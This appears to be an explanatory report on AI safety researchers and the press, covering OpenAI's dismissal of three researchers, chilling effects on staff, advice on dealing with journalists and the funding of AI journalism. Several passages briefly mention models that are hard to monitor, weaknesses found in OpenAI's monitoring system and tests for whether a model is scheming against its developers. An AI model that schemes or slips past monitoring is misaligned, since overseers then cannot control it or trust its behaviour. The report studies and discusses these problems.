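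Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they weren't neutral. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence about motive, because a company that wanted to back out of its promise quietly would be unlikely to have chosen that week. Companies also have more reason to enforce their rules on what outsiders may see when they are about to let more of them in.

### Phones, Signal and a letter from Congress

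On 22 October, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher formerly at Redwood. Signal is an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time. OpenAI considered it unapproved, but said that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

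The disappearing messages help OpenAI's case a little. An employer can't check what its staff told an outsider if the messages no longer exist, and a company that already suspects a leak will assume the worst. But many security-conscious people use disappearing messages for everything, so the setting doesn't show that anyone told Greenblatt a secret.

A week later, on 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could dismiss them for it. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups. They gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. Democrats were then the minority in the House, so they couldn't force OpenAI to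 answer.

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Depending on its wording, such a promise could go further than California's SB 53, which doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators or newspapers.

In its X post about the dismissals, OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, NPR reported. By 23 October it was finalising contracts with outside assessors but hadn't given a date. Signed contracts would partly address the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The contracts would also have to guarantee METR enough access, because the letter also warned of "much more limited access and scope".

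### Evaluators and reporters

The reported dispute is about contact with METR, an outside evaluator, not with journalists. METR sees a company's records with the company's permission, which reporters don't have. The case therefore can't show what OpenAI would do to an employee who gave an unapproved interview. The researchers' blunt posts in September had no reported consequences for three weeks. Evan Hubinger similarly kept his job at Anthropic after a blunter post.

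This may not reassure OpenAI employees much. Reporters also use Signal, often with disappearing messages, to protect their sources. Anyone who reads that security staff looked at colleagues' phones and found chats with an outside researcher will wonder whether security staff would also find chats with a reporter.

Staff may even consider a public post safer than a private conversation, because the company can read the whole post and see that it contains no secrets. If so, the dismissals will discourage private conversations with reporters more than posts on X. Reporters depend on such conversations, like those Axios had with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI before Coxon resigned.

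### Did the dismissals silence colleagues?

Korbak and colleagues wrote in a letter that internal and external communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also mentioned rumours, including one about a board-level memo that OpenAI had never raised with them. They presumably heard all this from people still at the company, but the letter doesn't quote any of them.

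OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The denial suggests that the leader thought some staff needed to hear it. Forlini described continuing controversy within the company, so not everyone had gone quiet. But arguing with a colleague about someone else's dismissal is easier than telling a manager that a model isn't safe.

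Better evidence is hard to get, because people who are afraid to speak don't usually tell reporters so. If no current employees complain in public, they may be content or frightened, and an anonymous staff survey could help show which. METR could also say whether its contacts at OpenAI had become slower to answer questions, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

Staff had disagreed with the company before October. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, an idea the petition called "pacing", as Wang did. Three dismissals are few by comparison, and nobody has shown that signing the petition harmed anyone.

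Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had also warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin found this in the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Even if nobody loses a job, an answer like that also discourages people from speaking up, because it suggests that doing so is a waste of effort.

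The researchers' best argument is that unclear rules discourage employees from talking to outsiders. If OpenAI had told everyone not to use Signal with outsiders, a careful employee could switch to an approved app and keep talking to METR. But when three people lose their jobs and their colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong, the only safe course is to talk to outsiders as little as possible, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Some chilling effect is therefore likely, though there is no good way yet to estimate its size.

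The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Writing these rules would take little effort. They might well be stricter than past practice, but employees would at least know what they were allowed to do.

### What a dismissal can cost

Losing a job may be worse in a field of perhaps a thousand people, because almost anyone who might hire the three researchers next will know somebody at OpenAI to ask. The three had moved between a handful of employers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

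The accusation may do more harm than the dismissal. A lab has to trust new staff with its secrets, so it will hesitate to hire someone a competitor has publicly accused of mishandling secrets. An evaluator may care less about OpenAI's opinion, but it needs the labs' cooperation. If METR hired Korbak, for example, OpenAI might refuse to let him work on its models.

Researchers also have money at stake. Employees normally lose their unvested equity when they leave, as Coxon did at Anthropic. A researcher with $4 million in equity vesting evenly over four years would lose $2.5 million if the company dismissed her after 18 months. Even if she had never thought of that money as a reason to stay quiet, she would probably think of it when a reporter called.

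Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the United States. The H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, depends on having an employer. Someone who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A researcher with children in a Californian school might reasonably decide that one quote isn't worth the risk. Korbak and colleagues mention neither visas nor equity in their letter, so these risks may not have affected them.

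Dismissed researchers also lose access to the strongest models, which is harder to value in money. At OpenAI, Korbak had worked on why the Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. An outsider can experiment with a released model but usually can't inspect how the company trained it, or test the next one before release. METR and Redwood did test OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found weaknesses, according to EconoTimes, but in a three-week pilot that the company had permitted. For someone who joined a lab mainly to make its models safer, losing this access could matter more than the salary.

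### Critics who did well

Some outspoken researchers have done well after leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike said the company's safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and soon had a job at Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Paul Christiano, who has long warned of AI takeover, returned in 2026 as a board member. Daniel Kokotajlo reached a far larger audience after he resigned than as an employee.

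All three left by choice, though, and no one accused them of leaking. A closer comparison is with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* put the dismissals in the context of an internal power struggle. By Aschenbrenner's own account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage.

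Aschenbrenner later wrote a widely read series of essays about AI and started an investment fund, and Izmailov went to work at Anthropic. Izmailov's case is more encouraging for Korbak, Wang and Balesni because it shows that another lab will sometimes hire someone OpenAI has accused of leaking.

These examples are probably too optimistic a guide to what happens to other critics. People hear about the ones who became famous or found good jobs, but a junior researcher who lost a post and left the field would be unlikely to appear in the news. Leike could also expect job offers because he had co-led a large team, and a researcher two years out of university has much less reason to expect them.

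Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have both gained influence since leaving OpenAI, and reporters can find and quote them more easily, but neither now works as a safety researcher at a lab.

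## Efforts to bring researchers and reporters together

Reporters often need a safety researcher to explain how a test works or to say whether a company's claim is plausible. Some people have tried to persuade more researchers to answer such questions, and others pay and train reporters so that they know whom to call and what to ask.

### The argument for talking

In 2025 an AI reporter wrote *Why Talk to Journalists* for people in AI safety. The reporter mainly argues that most plans for making AI safe depend on companies, governments or the public acting, and news stories reach all three. Stories about ChatGPT and "AI psychosis", for example, also reached OpenAI's investors and staff, who can put pressure on the company.

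A single quote can change what a story is about. In the CNN report on a suicide linked to ChatGPT, the former OpenAI employee said only that "the race is incredibly intense" and that the companies were all rushing to release products. This connected one death to the whole industry's approach to safety, a link that a journalist might miss or lack the authority to make alone. AP probably would not have run the quote under its rules, because it was an unnamed person's opinion.

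The reporter wants researchers' help with several kinds of story, from wrongdoing at AI companies to explanations of basic concepts. Stories about safety research probably suit a cautious researcher best. A researcher can explain how to test whether a model is scheming (secretly working against its developers) without revealing a secret or criticising anyone, although a lab employee would still need the press office's permission.

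Some lab staff justify their jobs by telling themselves that they would blow the whistle if necessary. One reporter advises them to practise talking to journalists about unimportant stories now, so that they aren't doing it for the first time in a crisis. That was good advice in 2025, but it looks riskier at OpenAI now that security staff there have asked researchers to unlock their phones.

One commenter found the piece Machiavellian because its reasons for talking to journalists include gaining attention, feeling important and steering the discourse. The commenter thought most people help because they believe it is right, and the reporter conceded that some sources do. Appealing to that motive may persuade researchers more effectively, since those who already distrust the press probably won't want to use it to steer people.

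Others in the field have objected to seeking publicity at all. In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, forum users argued over whether safety researchers should accept nearly every interview, even if some details came out wrong. Opponents feared that the public would hear only that AI was powerful, and that this would attract more people to build it. They pointed out that people worried about safety had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection was reasonable, but it is much weaker now that investors and governments already know AI is powerful.

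### Terms before information

The same reporter's practical guide, *How to Talk to Journalists*, describes agreeing on terms before sharing anything as probably the most important step. If a researcher says, "This is on background, but our monitor missed half the attacks," the reporter hasn't had a chance to agree, so he may print the remark with her name.

The terms also cover only what the reporter publishes. They don't stop him from telling other people who the source was, so a researcher who wants to keep the conversation itself secret has to ask for that separately. Reporters are usually discreet anyway, and many editors don't ask for a source's name.

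Researchers should nearly always speak on the record when they want coverage of a paper or when a reporter calls them as experts. They need to be more careful when leaking something or chatting to a journalist at a party.

The guide suggests that researchers ask the reporter what the angle is, who else he is talking to, what he has heard so far and when the article will come out. The answers make it easier to recognise a hostile story early.

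Reporters who ask intrusive questions often don't know that the subject is sensitive, and a plain refusal works better than a clever evasion. In a few high-stakes interviews, though, a reporter may ask, "Why do you think the CEO fired them?" before anyone has confirmed the firing, and a source who answers has confirmed it. The reporter may also rephrase a question a few minutes after the source has dodged it.

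A researcher can offer a reporter a forthcoming paper under embargo, which means the reporter sees it early and agrees not to publish before a set time. This might have helped with Sam Bowman's finding about Claude, because a reporter who gets a 120-page system card two days early has time to find the conditions in it. An exclusive gives one outlet a head start, often 30 minutes to two hours. That outlet becomes keener to cover the work, but its competitors have to hurry to catch up.

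### The complaint about selective quotation

Readers of the reporter's posts accepted that journalists rarely make quotes up, but they worried about which words get into print. One asked whether a person can claim to say only true things while typing them into a program that posts the opposite. The reporter said that inverting a source's statement is against the rules, but admitted that journalists "do cherry-pick, which presents similar problems". Another reader thought the usual fault was technically true but misleading statements. The reporter agreed that this happens, and called coverage of data centres' water use an example of it at its worst.

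These readers had a point, and asking for accurate quotation doesn't solve the problem. One of them records interviews and gets permission to publish the recordings, an arrangement the reader calls "on the record in both directions". A recording lets the researcher show what the reporter left out, though it can't prevent selective quotation. A lab's press office might not allow this arrangement, and most people who read the story will never hear the recording.

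*How to Talk to Journalists* quotes Nathan Young, who says he deals with journalists "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers", though he does talk to the ones he trusts. When he published his advice, a reader suggested a public list of journalists, with examples of how accurately each had represented people. This seems better than avoiding the press, which hurts careful reporters as much as careless ones.

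### Katja Grace's experience

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, takes almost none of these precautions herself. She talks to journalists as much as possible, has no particular agenda, and agrees if they want to watch her in an unusual situation. *The New Yorker* called her "an oversharer", which she considers accurate.

She has talked to maybe hundreds of journalists and can recall about two cases where the coverage felt unfair or unfriendly, though she may have forgotten some. If she has talked to 200, that is about one in a hundred.

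Grace has several theories about why other people's experience with journalists is so much worse than hers. They may expect too much, and call a summary a lie when she would call it imperfect. She has heard people complain that a magazine article contained personal anecdotes instead of covering a technical paper, and she thinks they misunderstand the value of such an article. She also minds the risk less. If a journalist lied about her, she would say so in public, and other journalists might then come to talk to her. Or reporters may notice when someone treats them as an enemy, and become suspicious in return.

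She doesn't know which theory is right, so she doesn't recommend her approach to others. She also says it might be different if she had more to hide. That is the main reason to doubt her approach would work at a lab, where an employee who overshares could reveal how the next model works. It should suit researchers at universities and nonprofits better, who make up more than half of the field.

### A call for lab staff to speak out

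In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński asked researchers to do much more than give interviews. They argued that people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, but who thought the race between labs was unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban, should say so in public and press their employers to let others do the same. They wanted everyone else to praise those who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and don't.

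Their main reason is that people coordinate only if they know what others want. Suppose 100 researchers at a lab would each publicly support a ban if 20 colleagues did too. If none of them knows what the others think, nobody speaks, and all 100 seem content to a politician. If 20 speak up first, the other 80 can follow.

Ishual and Bagiński also feared that people who stay silent adjust their opinions to their jobs, one reasonable compromise at a time. Buteau had argued about this with friends at labs, who worried about losing face with colleagues or even getting fired. He told them that calling for rules that bind every company was more loyal than asking their own employer to slow down alone. In his composite of these conversations, the friend accepts the logic but says "the vibes are all wrong".

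Several lab employees replied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. A colleague who works on making models more capable opposed a ban or pause on AI in general, partly because it would deprive people of the technology's benefits, but would happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. An Anthropic employee with a similar job called the world's approach "incredibly reckless" and said that employees didn't suffer much for expressing such views inside Anthropic.

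Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, made the fullest case against the proposal and also described press-office permission as a "repeated game". He had recently been a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

He disagreed with the policy itself. He thought a ban might be nice in theory but wasn't remotely feasible politically, and he didn't consider alignment so hard that every other plan was doomed. He also doubted that statements by staff would change anything. Geoffrey Hinton was already making such statements and the labs' chief executives weren't, so he thought a few more names would make little difference. Even if half of the labs' safety staff called for a shutdown, he expected the other half to disagree, and outsiders would still see a divided field.

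Nanda also worried that public statements would lead senior managers to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them when it mattered. He didn't expect a lab to fire anyone for a single statement, since that would create a martyr. He thought someone who wanted to change a lab's opinion would do better to write a memo and circulate it inside the company.

Nate Soares, who had written a book arguing for a ban, answered that politicians notice what lab staff leave out. An official who hears that AI is risky, but never that the people building it want everyone to stop, may conclude that they aren't serious about the risk. Soares suggested that a researcher on a podcast could mention in passing that stopping would be better, then return to the technical subject. He thought 12 respected people at one lab would be enough to start changing its culture.

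A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had once agreed with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. While working at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, this person had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to be afraid of.

Another commenter called the demand that outsiders judge researchers by whether they speak out a threat. Buteau denied this and compared such judgment to thinking less of someone who takes all the pizza at a conference. The pressure could defeat its own purpose, because a reporter has less reason to believe a researcher who calls for a ban if her friends will respect her only when she does.

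### What 2026 did to these arguments

Nanda had said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees called for everyone, including their own company, to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed the July 2026 petition for "pacing" AI development.

This doesn't show that he was wrong, because pacing is much milder than a ban and closer to what Gao had written. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, also backed the call. An Anthropic employee takes little risk by agreeing with the chief executive. The petition does show that many staff will support a public statement if it is moderate and others sign it too.

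He doubted that insiders would add much to what Hinton had already said, but that doubt has not held up well. Evan Hubinger gave odds of extinction similar to Hinton's, but his post from inside Anthropic became worldwide news. Readers responded to hearing it from someone who was building the technology and intended to continue.

Nanda was right that most statements get little attention. Mrinank Sharma's warning in February 2026 drew a tiny fraction of the attention that Jacob Coxon's did in September. A researcher who is thinking about posting will probably get a reaction closer to Sharma's, or a far smaller one. Attention also doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Politicians responded to the September posts within days, but their responses fell far short of the international agreement Buteau and Bagiński wanted.

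The argument about influence inside the company is the hardest to test. Soares pointed out in 2025 that Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep working at Anthropic, and Hubinger's post a year later supports this. But outsiders can't see whether managers now listen to Hubinger less. The dismissals at OpenAI don't settle the question either, because the reported dispute was about sensitive information. Nanda wrote that labs vary a lot, so he could be right about Google DeepMind and wrong about Anthropic.

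A researcher who thinks a ban would fail has no duty to ask for one, and her silence about it isn't evidence of cowardice. Reporters could make more use of disagreement among researchers. A story that quoted Nanda and Gao disagreeing would tell readers more about the field than another quote from Hinton.

Staff have also taken sides in public through political donations. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political group that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backs a rival network that had announced more than $100 million. The employees' donations got their opinion into the news without an interview.

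### Training reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that started in 2022, focuses on reporters rather than researchers. In early 2025 Shakeel Hashim, who edits its publication *Transformer*, estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and another 100 part-time. The estimate seems low, and Tarbell had a reason to stress the shortage. But if it is even roughly right, there are several safety researchers for every journalist who follows AI closely.

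Tarbell's main programme lasts a year. Fellows spend three months on a remote course about AI and journalism, meet for a week, and then work in a newsroom for nine months, according to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page. Hosts have included CBS News, TIME and *MIT Technology Review*. The table shows how much Tarbell had done by September 2025 and what it hoped to do if it raised another $6.4 million.

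| Programme | What it pays for | By September 2025 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Training and a newsroom placement | 25 placements | 20 fellows a year in 2026 |
| Reporting grants | Single projects, at $1,000 to $15,000 each | More than 25 projects | $800,000 in 2026 |
| Residencies | Time for senior writers to study AI | 3 journalists | 8 a year by 2027 |
| *Transformer* | Tarbell's own news and analysis | More than 6,000 subscribers | More than 40,000 |

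Tarbell also planned to test grants to whole newsrooms in 2026, with a budget of $500,000. By October 2026, it had pledged at least $10 million through the end of 2027. The money can pay for new reporting teams, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants went to two projects at NPR, including $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

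The effect on safety researchers is less clear. Tarbell reported that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, which can't have been more than about ten people at that stage. Its figures cover journalists, projects and subscribers, but don't show whom the resulting stories quote.

The best evidence comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. He wrote in support of Tarbell that several of its journalists had contacted him for stories. He said they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues, but they had read the paper, asked about the limits of the work, and made far fewer factual errors. He stressed that he didn't mean they agreed with him.

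This kind of improvement would have helped with the problem Bowman found. But the evidence for it is one man's impression, and he was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time. Someone could check it fairly easily by taking 50 stories by fellows and 50 by other reporters at the same outlets, then asking the researchers in them to mark the errors, as Maier did with the sources of local American news.

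### Who pays the reporters

People have argued more about Tarbell's funding than about its results. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in total from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it.

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, a Tarbell fellow. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story, and NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

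The note should have been there from the start. Still, the institute had given Tarbell $150,000, less than 1% of its income, and Tani wrote that OpenAI wasn't objecting to the reporting itself. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangement at several host newsrooms said fellows answer to the newsroom's editors.

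Critics of the arrangement see it as free labour that favours one ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the accusation in its headline, but also quotes Tarbell as saying it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice about the arrangement when trust in the media is at a record low. His own outlet, Semafor, briefly took a fellow but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

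Tarbell's independence rules seem to address the cruder worry that a donor could order or kill a story, but they can't make the centre neutral about which subjects matter. Tarbell says in its fundraising appeal that it wants every major newsroom to have reporters who understand AI's "societal-scale risks", and the people who apply for its year-long programme probably take those risks more seriously than the average journalist.

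Coefficient Giving also funds a good deal of AI safety research, so the same foundation may be supporting both the reporter and the expert quoted in a story. Even if the quote is accurate and the expert well chosen, a reader who found out later would feel misled. Newsrooms could avoid this by disclosing who funds the reporter and the expert.

OpenAI, like safety donors, funds journalism. It is putting another $10 million into a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Half of that is credit for OpenAI's own products. The programme mainly helps newsrooms use AI, so it is unlikely to get many safety researchers quoted.

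The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, also trains reporters to investigate AI, but its interests differ from Tarbell's. According to its *AI Accountability Network* page, 35 fellows have reported in 29 countries, on subjects such as government surveillance and automated decisions about welfare. When the Center announced nine more fellows in 2026, in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accused large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A reporter on this programme learns a lot about AI but has little reason to call an alignment researcher. Better-trained reporters will therefore quote more safety researchers only if they also think AI safety is important.

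### Training researchers, and making them easier to find

Media training for scientists usually consists of practice interviews and advice on keeping answers short. *How to Talk to Journalists* says there is little mystery to it, because the important lessons fit in one post. Practice might still help a nervous speaker, but evidence from other sciences is discouraging.

In 2021 Margaret Rubega and colleagues published a controlled experiment on a semester-long communication course for science students. Audiences rated the students before and after the course, along with similar students who hadn't taken it. The trained students improved very slightly, and no more than the untrained ones. The ratings also varied widely, so the audiences didn't agree on what good communication was. The experiment didn't involve journalists, and a course aimed at interviews might do better. But labs and nonprofits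 that pay for training can't conclude that it works from the fact that participants enjoyed it.

Changing what researchers write may do more. Some of the British team that had studied exaggeration in health news later ran a trial with nine press offices, editing press releases to match the strength of the evidence. News stories tended to follow the more careful wording where the press office had kept it, and the careful releases got about as much coverage as the others. This is encouraging for safety researchers who fear they will lose coverage if they put a qualification in the first sentence.

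Other sciences also have services that find experts for reporters. The Science Media Centre in London, which opened in 2002, keeps a list of scientists willing to talk, holds press briefings, and sends out comments when a story breaks. SciLine, at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, finds scientists for American reporters on deadline. Both save reporters time by offering experts whose credentials have already been checked and who have agreed to take calls. Lack of time was the main reason British technology journalists gave for returning to the same people.

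Critics complain such a centre gains too much influence over which experts get heard. This would be a serious worry for AI safety, where researchers disagree strongly about which approaches will work. A list of only people who expect a catastrophe, or only people the labs like, would replace one narrow set of sources with another.

The people running a directory could measure its usefulness by recording each request, whether the researcher replied before the deadline, and whether the published story quoted the researcher by name. A directory would probably help most with researchers at nonprofits and universities, who can often talk freely but whose names few reporters know. Researchers at the labs could join too, but reporters might still have to wait for the press office.
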